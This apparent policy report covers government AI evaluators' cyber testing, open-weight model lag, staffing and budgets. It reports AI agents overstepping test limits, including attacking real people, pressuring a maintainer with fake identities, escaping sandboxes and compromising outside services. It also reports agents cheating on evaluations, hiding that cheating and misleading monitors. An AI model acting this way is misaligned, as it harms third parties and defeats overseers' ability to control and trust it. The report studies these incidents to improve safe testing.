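Events in 2026 support the forecast. In June, MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported AISI's view that open models could soon gain cyber skills like those of Mythos. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July suggested this was still some way off. The model reached step 17 of The Last Ones cyber range on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished it in one of ten attempts. It never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while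 the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and the weights followed in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about level with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 had come out in June, four months before K3.1 Pro launched and five months before its weights were released. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

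The judgement that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 are "about level" rests on few attempts. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). With samples this small, either model's true success rate could be more than double the other's.

The test may also understate what users can get from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes this as a deliberate reduction in the model's ability to write working exploits. An attacker with the weights could try to train that ability back in. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude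 Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, AISI tested the model as Moonshot offered it through its service, so the result doesn't show how well the reduction would withstand such retraining.

Estimates of the lag also depend on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index compiled by Epoch AI and estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than AISI did for the model's predecessor on short tasks.

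| Open-weight model | Type of test | Tester | Lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | AISI | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | AISI | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | CAISSI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects | CAISSI | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Barry | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | AISI | 4–5 |

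These figures don't show the lag narrowing steadily. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, a month longer than its earlier estimate. Governments would be safer planning for the short end of the range, because being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, in November 2026, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could finish it. A lag of four to seven months would put the first open-weight model that can finish it between March and June 2027.

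This forecast could be wrong in either direction. A few companies, most of them Chinese, produce the leading open-weight models, and the lag would grow quickly if they stopped publishing weights. The lag could be shorter for attackers who fine-tune the models, because AISI measures it using open-weight models as released. If evaluators have only a few days with a closed model and miss one of its abilities, they also can't warn anyone that the ability will soon be freely available.

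Developers can lengthen the warning period by holding back the weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

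Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but AISI's results later in the year make the warning hard to dismiss. The weights are now public, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face reports about 410,000 downloads in a month.

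Two weeks is too short to gain many of the benefits of such a delay. It is half the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most evaluations, and users can later train away many of the controls a developer adds in that time. Defenders did get two weeks to use the model through Z.ai's service before attackers could run it privately. A government could have used the delay for a worst-case training run only if Z.ai had shared the weights early and the government's team already had the hardware, training tasks and graders.

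## Running high-effort tests safely

A model that evaluators have equipped to attack a practice network can also attack a real one. High-effort tests make this more likely because they copy an attacker's conditions. Internet access lets the model download hacking tools, switching off its filters lets it take dangerous steps they might have blocked, and a large token budget lets it work for hours or days with nobody watching. These conditions raise the model's score but also remove barriers that might have prevented an accident.

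### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models, for a total of 122 runs, to compare a new cyber range with an older one. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

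In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledged that some attempts had come close to succeeding and that alert people, not technical barriers, had stopped them.

The unsanctioned actions began on Saturday 25 July. On Tuesday morning, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but this was up to three days after the first unsanctioned action.

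Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The 21% may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start behaving this way unprompted. Evaluators also have to isolate runs from one another, because agents can communicate through any public website they can write to.

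AISI gives several causes. The task was hard and the agents were persistent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

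AISI had already had a warning that an unsolvable task and an open internet connection can lead a model beyond the limits of a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published a week before the alert, describes an earlier test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, and AISI strengthened those systems.

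Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but not enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An instruction in the original task might work better than one in a summary, but even a much lower failure rate would be dangerous over hundreds of runs on the open internet.

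### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work after making three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Teams now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. The design changes include checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. AISI (2026) now requires the environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

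These changes make tests somewhat less realistic. An agent that can download tools from an approved copy of a software library but can't post to public websites still has most of what it needs to attack a practice network. Both Astra models took over Zero Energy in November without internet access, so isolation doesn't rule out a strong result. Isolation reduces realism more when the attack depends on the internet, for example when the attacker has to research a company's staff and deceive one of them. Evaluators can simulate the websites and the people, but the model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

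Staff from several AISI teams did the work over about two months, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so the work took up roughly a third to a half of that lag. AISI continued some testing. On 28 September, for instance, it published results for GPT-6 Astra from a fully simulated test of unsanctioned attacks.

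### Cutting off the internet

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A blanket suspension of internet access is quick and doesn't require anyone to judge the risk of each test. But a government evaluator trying to match real attackers loses more from it, because those attackers have the internet. AISI's approach keeps internet access possible but depends on staff to decide when to allow it and to run the controls.

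Either approach fails if the network isn't set up as the evaluators think it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into real outside systems during tests. The evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past restrictions meant to keep them offline. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that the agents compromised four services, including Hugging Face. Security experts told Alspach that the most capable models may need test environments with no connection to outside networks.

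| Tester | Internet access during the test | How agents reached real systems | Later remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Deliberately open | Used the access AISI had given them | Controls on access, live monitoring, task checks |
| Anthropic | Meant to be off | A misconfiguration left it on | Suspended live access in all internal evaluations |
| OpenAI | Restricted | Got past the restrictions | Offline environments with several layers of isolation |

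Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A government evaluator could use the same method, provided it fixes any weaknesses found before the real test begins.

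A sandbox can also leak information to the agent inside it. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Cheating, refusals and broken tools

The persistence that led agents out of bounds in July can also make test scores wrong. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. It found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the web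 for published solutions, probed the scoring software for the answer, or attacked machines that weren't the target. CAISSI also found agents cheating in its evaluations.

If a model finds the flag by cheating and nobody notices, the scoring software records a success that the model didn't earn. Refusals and software faults have the opposite effect. Suppose a model would solve a share $s$ of tasks honestly. Refusals or faults spoil a share $f$ of attempts, and a share $c$ succeed through undetected cheating. The measured score is then

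$$m = c + (1 - f - c)\,s.$$

With $s$ at 40% and $f$ at 30%, a model that never cheats scores 28%. With the same values, a model that cheats successfully in 20% of attempts scores 40%. That score is correct only because the two errors cancel out, so it gives evaluators no reason to look for either problem.

A 30% loss to refusals is plausible. AISI examined transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 and found that one had failed to engage with its task in at least 30% of attempts. This model usually entered its refusals into the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

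Correcting a score is harder than finding the fault. In the example, removing the spoiled and cheated attempts leaves half of the total, of which 40% succeeded. But a model may cheat more on tasks it can't solve honestly, in which case the remaining tasks are easier and the corrected score is too high. Counting the cheated attempts as failures gives 29%, which is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again, if there is time.

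Evaluators shouldn't simply discard attempts in which the model cheated, because a real attacker doesn't have to follow the rules of a test. Breaking into the scoring system shows a good deal of hacking ability, though looking up a published answer shows little.

AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated its published results, because it reviews transcripts by hand. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheating significantly affected, as an example of how cheating can invalidate results.

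Models that cheated didn't reliably admit it when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI instead used a second AI model to read the record of each attempt and label suspicious actions, and checked this monitor against cases that people had identified. The monitor still misses some cheating, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

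Monitors for harmful actions can be misled in a similar way. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can make misbehaviour harder for a monitor to catch. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason. A monitor therefore has to check whether an agent's actions stay within the limits of the test, regardless of how the agent justifies them.

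### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records the task, the model's comments and visible reasoning, the commands it ran and their output. AISI's study covered 6,390 transcripts, from ten attempts by each of the nine models at 71 tasks. Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts to learn what to search for, then compared the lengths and types of messages, and finally searched for particular phrases.

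Some of the problems were easy to miss. Several models stopped working partway through and asked the user for help, rather than refusing outright. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode even though AISI had set it to "high". A reviewer needs to know the scaffold well to spot a faulty setting, and needs security experience to tell a sensible line of attack from one that breaks the rules.

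Transcripts take longer to read as the token budget grows. Many of these ran to more than 10,000 words, or 40 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If transcripts grew in proportion to the budget, one from a 50-million-token attempt would take about 13 hours to read. The 355 scored runs in the campaign costed earlier would take about 4,700 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time. The real figure is probably lower, because models spend much of a budget re-reading earlier text. Still, no team could read everything in a four-day test window, and the readers could easily cost more than the tokens.

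Software can do much of the work of reading test transcripts, but someone has to choose the right ones to scan. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That scan left out a set of tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August and found a fourth incident, from January.

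It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how often the method misses an incident.

Secrecy also limits who can read the transcripts. Transcripts from a successful test may contain working attacks, and even intelligence agencies have failed to keep their own attacks from leaking. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let only a small number of researchers see the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions.

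### What an evaluator needs before raising its effort

Before evaluators switch off a model's filters or lengthen its runs, they need engineers who can build a network that blocks outside connections by default, test that network with a strong model, and keep runs separate from each other. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends giving agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

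The evaluator also needs someone able to stop a test at any hour. A single run on Zero Energy can take more than 40 hours, so testing will continue through nights and weekends. Covering all 168 hours of the week with one person on watch takes four or five full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. An automated monitor with an engineer on call would need fewer people, but only if the monitor can block an action by itself, because an engineer woken by an alert may respond too late.

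For the results to be valid, the team needs security specialists who can check that each task is solvable and read enough transcripts to judge the score. Even experienced teams make setup errors, as AISI did on Zero Energy after reviewing its test design. It makes sense to run a small pilot at the new token budget, read every transcript and fix the faults before paying for the full set of runs. If the reviewers can't keep up, the evaluator should run fewer attempts.

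AISI has published much of the software for this work, including a sandboxing toolkit and two tools for reviewing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. A new evaluator therefore doesn't have to build everything itself, but it still has to hire people who can run these tools and judge the results.

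## Staff, pay and budgets of government evaluators

Each part of a high-effort test needs a different specialist. Elicitation researchers build scaffolds, tune prompts and decide whether a low score is due to the model's limits or to weak elicitation. Training engineers fine-tune models and write the graders for reinforcement learning. Cyber and biology experts design realistic tasks and judge the answers, and security engineers build the isolated networks where the tests run.

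Recruiters often want several of these skills in one person. NIST, which hires for CAISI, advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" to evaluate American and foreign models, run machine-learning experiments, maintain the software and brief officials. It also advertised for an expert in offensive hacking to keep the centre's tests close to what real attackers do, and for someone to adapt biological AI models for testing and assemble the test data.

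All three adverts use a fast-track hiring power for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", so that phrase can't show which specialists are scarcest. The cyber advert gives better evidence, because it requires applicants to already hold a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence (TS/SCI). LawAI, a think tank on AI law, reports in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that getting this clearance can take from six months to over a year. The centre therefore has to recruit mainly from people who have worked in or for the military and intelligence agencies, and probably few of them also have experience getting the most out of frontier models.

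Training engineers are probably about as hard to find, because AI companies do most of the large-scale training. Neither AISI nor CAISSI reported fine-tuning the open-weight models they assessed in July 2026, though they may have lacked time or hardware as well as people. Biologists should be easier to borrow. IFP expects CAISSI to develop its tests for biological and chemical weapons with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have relevant expertise.

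### Headcount and budgets

AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff by the end of the 2025–26 financial year, according to the annual accounts of DSIT, the science ministry that then housed it. CAISSI has no equally clear public figure, but its budget limits how many people it can employ.

In November 2026, ABC News put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million (£60 million) for AISI. IFP counts about $15 million for CAISSI, which equals a year's appropriation of $10 million plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government IT. CAISSI received the loan over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the $10 million figure is probably closer to CAISSI's current budget, unless some of the loan is left.

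Both governments have proposed increases. In October 2026, the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, that would raise AISI's annual budget by about two-thirds. The same package includes £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which may compete with AISI for biologists.

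The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year. Of this, $16 million would pay for new work, including rapid tests of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview came out. Five weeks into that fiscal year, ABC News still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million, so CAISI had apparently not yet received the increase.

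### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run its core tests on new American and foreign models. It estimates that the full job would take $84 million a year, which would also let CAISI test more often and more widely, and work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects.

The estimate starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's own accounts, to get an all-in cost of about $350,000 per post. It then adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads. On top of that combined base, it allows 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. If $P$ is the staff cost, the total budget is

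$$T = 1.10P \times (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298P.$$

With a total of \$84 million, the base is $84/1.18 \approx \$71.2$ million, and the compute budget is 8% of that, or about \$5.7 million. The same formula shows roughly what smaller budgets would buy.

| Annual budget | Posts at $350,000 each | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million (appropriation only) | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 | $1.0 million |
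| $26 million (limited centre) | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million (equipped centre) | 185 | $5.7 million |

These headcounts are estimates. IFP applies one salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff. But 22 posts would give CAISSI's six teams fewer than four people each. Long tests need round-the-clock monitoring, which would occupy about a fifth of those staff.

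Much of the $84 million would pay for work other than elicitation. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. If both sums are entirely staff costs, they would pay for about 109 posts, close to the number of technical staff at AISI today. The rest of the money would cover support staff, overheads, contracts, compute and tasks such as representing the US in standards bodies.

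A compute budget of $5.7 million is generous for ordinary tests. The campaign costed earlier came to at most about $85,000 per model, so the budget would cover more than 60 such campaigns. Fine-tuning and very long tasks would use it up much faster. The centre would spend nearly $5.6 million if it tested ten models at $85,000 each, gave three of them a worst-case training run at the $1 million estimated earlier, and tested four models on 71 week-long tasks, with five attempts at each task, at about $426,000 per model.

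So the equipped centre could afford a few full-effort tests a year if nothing went wrong and it spent no compute on research. The limited centre could afford one worst-case training run and some ordinary campaigns. CAISI couldn't afford even one worst-case run from the share of its $10 million appropriation that the formula gives to compute, although the national laboratories might lend it processors.

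The method's weakest part is that it ties compute to salaries. The compute a test needs depends on the number of models, the length of the tasks and the token budget, not on how many people a centre employs. IFP also assumes that test suites can last for many years before needing major updates, which would let engineers move on to other work. But two models solved Zero Energy on its first use, which suggests that cyber ranges, at least, need major updates sooner. The $84 million estimate may therefore be too low for a centre that keeps its hardest tests current.

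IFP's figure isn't an outlier, though IFP wants Congress to spend more and so had reason to compare CAISI with well-funded bodies. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### Pay and hiring rules

Recruitment notices show what the two bodies offer. AISI's terms appear in its *Expression of Interest*, its careers page (*Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*) and an advert carried by Tech Nation, *Cyber Security researcher*. CAISSI's appear in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the cyber advert described above and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, which is for a research scientist post.

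| | AISI | CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical salary | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000), August 2026 | $120,579–$195,200 for the research scientist, December 2025 |
| Length of service | At least 24 months for the cyber post | Cyber post can be extended to four years |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical roles, with visa sponsorship | US citizens only |
| Clearance | Basic check for everyone, more for some roles | Current TS/SCI for the cyber post |
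| Technical posts open in autumn 2026 | None in November | None on any of six teams at the end of September |

The top salaries are almost identical at October's exchange rate. AISI pays a "technical allowance" on top of a civil service salary, outside the usual pay framework for government digital staff. At the highest level, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000. AISI's employer pension contribution is nearly 29% of the base salary alone, or about 15% of total pay at that level.

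AISI's pay hasn't kept up with prices. AISI offered £85,000 to £135,000 for Levels 4 to 6 in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and the same range in 2026. Base salaries rose between those years, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount.

AI companies pay far more than government evaluators. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times CAISI's top advertised salary. A few very large awards can raise the average, so a typical engineer probably gets much less, but the stock comes on top of a salary. No government evaluator can match that pay across a whole team. Paying 100 specialists $1 million each would cost more than AISI's current budget.

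Governments have to attract people in other ways. AISI offers early access to several companies' models, plenty of compute, freedom to publish and direct contact with the Prime Minister's office. Researchers at an AI company usually can't study its competitors' unreleased models. CAISI can offer similar access, but it appeals less to people who want to publish now that it has stopped releasing its research, although NIST still issues its draft guidance.

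The citizenship rule probably excludes many good candidates from CAISI, since LawAI says a significant share of AI experts in the US aren't citizens. AISI can hire almost anyone for technical work, but residence rules limit who can do some tasks. Security Clearance, a common British vetting level, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, the level for the most secret work, ten. A researcher who has just moved from California could improve a scaffold straight away but might wait years for access to intelligence on a foreign state's hackers.

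Neither body was advertising technical posts in the autumn of 2026, despite the shortages. CAISSI may have no money for them. AISI may not yet have used the October funding to open vacancies, or it may have been recruiting through its open call for expressions of interest.

### Departures and changes of leader

CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have struggled to keep a director. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first head, left in February 2025 after a year (Insurance Journal, 2025). Around then, the institute could have lost almost everyone else. On the new administration's first day, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* says that virtually all of the institute's staff were on probation. The personnel office later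 clarified that it wasn't ordering dismissals, and the threat passed.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director and dropped him within days. A department official said it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported instead that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, candidates to lead the centre can be disqualified for having worked at a leading AI company, even though that is the experience the centre most needs.

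The department then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still running the centre as well.

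AISI's leadership has changed nearly as often. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). In March 2025, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page listed Oliver Ilott as director. By December, the director was Adam Beaumont, who had joined "only a few months ago" (Beaumont (2025), *Our 2025 year in review*). The letter that the Prime Minister read to MPs in November 2026 came from two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The current careers page puts "former" before the titles of Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, who were research directors in 2025.

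AISI also lost its parent ministry. Burnham's government disbanded DSIT in the summer of 2026, and a minister told the House of Lords that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which is "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". AISI kept producing major results during those months, so the move doesn't seem to have stopped its testing.

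None of this gives a staff turnover rate for either body. ABC News mentions other departures from CAISI but not how many. AISI's technical staff grew while its leaders changed, so a new director doesn't necessarily mean that the people who build scaffolds and read transcripts have left too. Each departure matters more at a small centre. If CAISI has about 22 posts, it could lose much of what it knows about a test when one cyber specialist leaves.

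New recruits at CAISSI also have less job security than their contracts suggest. The adverts say that they may have to serve a one-year trial. Their employment ends after the trial unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". An evaluator could therefore lose the job because the agency didn't complete the paperwork.

### Ways to recruit and keep specialists

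The most direct remedy would be higher pay for the posts that are hardest to fill, which would cost much less than raising everyone's pay. An extra $200,000 each for 30 specialists comes to $6 million a year, or about 7% of IFP's budget for an equipped centre. Their pay would still be well below OpenAI's average, but it might be enough for someone who already wants to work in government. IFP notes that NIST can exceed the ordinary pay cap by using special scales for senior scientists or the "excepted service", which has its own hiring and pay rules. Intelligence agencies have similar schemes. CAISI's main obstacle is its budget, since $6 million is more than half its current appropriation.

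Fixed terms make the pay cut temporary. A researcher can spend two years in government and return to industry before their knowledge of how companies train models goes out of date. But if all of AISI's technical staff left after two years, it would have to replace about 50 people a year. Some staff would also be testing models from companies where they hoped to work next.

The US Tech Force offers fixed terms on a larger scale. The Office of Personnel Management launched it in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in government for two years, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. It mainly recruits people early in their careers and spreads them across many agencies. CAISI could use it to find software engineers, but the pay is no better than the centre's own, so the programme is unlikely to attract people who have trained frontier models.

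A secondment lets someone work in government while another organisation keeps them on its payroll. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows the government and the home organisation to share the cost, but excludes for-profit companies. That rules out AI companies, which employ many of the people CAISI needs, but still allows secondments from universities and non-profit research groups. CAISI also takes guest researchers (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*).

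Excluding companies doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan while he was an adviser to the Biden administration, and that the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan's research centre at Georgetown got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder had invested in Anthropic. This indirect link doesn't show that the money influenced any decision, but a company that receives a bad test result could use a similar link to attack the evaluator.

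Direct hires from AI companies have a more obvious conflict of interest, because many own shares or stock options in their former employer. Federal rules may require them to sell these holdings and may restrict their work afterwards. LawAI says having to sell is especially unappealing for a short appointment. An evaluator could keep these hires off tests of their former employer's models, but in a team of four that might leave nobody with the right skills. AISI has more staff, so it can reassign people more easily.

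### Emergency reserves

LawAI assumes that the government will never keep enough specialists on its permanent staff, and looks for ways to bring them in quickly during a crisis. Even the existing expedited methods routinely take three to six months, not counting the time needed for a security clearance. A specialist whom the government tries to hire when a dangerous closed model appears might therefore not start work until about the time anyone can download an equally capable model.

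LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear outside experts in advance, train them together regularly and call them up for short periods, with job protection like that of military reservists. LawAI also suggests retainer contracts that would let agencies call on outside teams immediately, and a new power to hire AI security experts. Agencies can already bring in people from private companies as temporary experts and consultants, but those people may not do the same work as regular employees, which could exclude them from much of the elicitation work at CAISI.

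In a high-effort test, reservists could help design a biology task or review a surprising break-in, since both need deep knowledge for a few days. They would be less useful for fine-tuning an unfamiliar model, which takes a team that knows its own hardware and software. Companies may refuse to release their staff in an emergency, when they need them most, and a reservist from one AI company would have an obvious conflict of interest in testing a competitor's model. In a window as short as the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, reservists would help only if they had already used the institute's tools in training exercises.

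### How much of the work AI can do

Hyperdimensional suggested in early 2025 that evaluations would become cheaper to build as AI systems learned to build them, and this has partly happened. Z.ai used agents to create and check practice environments for GLM-5.3, AgentFlow automatically searches for better scaffolds, and both AISI and Anthropic use models to review transcripts. If tools like these can do most of a tester's work, CAISI's small staff matters less, and a government could spend part of its salary budget on tokens.

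Reading every transcript in the earlier example would take about 4,700 hours. If an AI monitor picked out the 5% that needed human attention, the reading would fall to 235 hours. Finishing within a four-day window would still take seven or eight people working eight hours a day, and they would need enough expertise to judge the hardest cases.

Evaluators also can't automate the parts of the job that depend on distrusting a model. AISI's and Anthropic's monitors both have known gaps, and a monitor from the same family as the model under test may share that model's blind spots. Someone therefore has to check samples by hand and decide how far to trust the monitor.

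AI tools therefore reduce the need for people who tune prompts and read routine transcripts more than the need for experts in hacking, biology and training. They also strengthen the case for spending a larger share of the budget on compute, and a smaller share on staff, than IFP proposes. Moving the $3.5 million cost of ten posts into compute would raise the equipped centre's compute budget by about 60%. That would pay for three more worst-case training runs, if the centre had the engineers to run them.

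## How signals-intelligence agencies kept and lost technical staff

Signals-intelligence agencies hired mathematicians, engineers and hackers on government pay decades before anyone tested an AI model. For part of that time, they knew more about codes than anyone outside government. Their record shows what can keep specialists in public service and what happens when other employers start to compete for them.

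### When the state was ahead

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, showed that in principle they didn't need to. A receiver could hand out a key that locked messages but couldn't unlock them. Ellis didn't know of any mathematical operation that worked this way. Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes the product $n$. Anyone can then encrypt a message $m$, written as a number, by calculating

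$$c = m^n \bmod n,$$

which is the remainder after dividing $m^n$ by $n$. A receiver who knows $p$ and $q$ can reverse the calculation easily. By the methods known at the time, anyone else would first have had to work out the two primes from $n$.

In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea, and a method like Williamson's, in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a more general version of Cocks's scheme in 1977. GCHQ had been two to six years ahead, but it had found no practical use for the discovery with the computers of the day. It kept the work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

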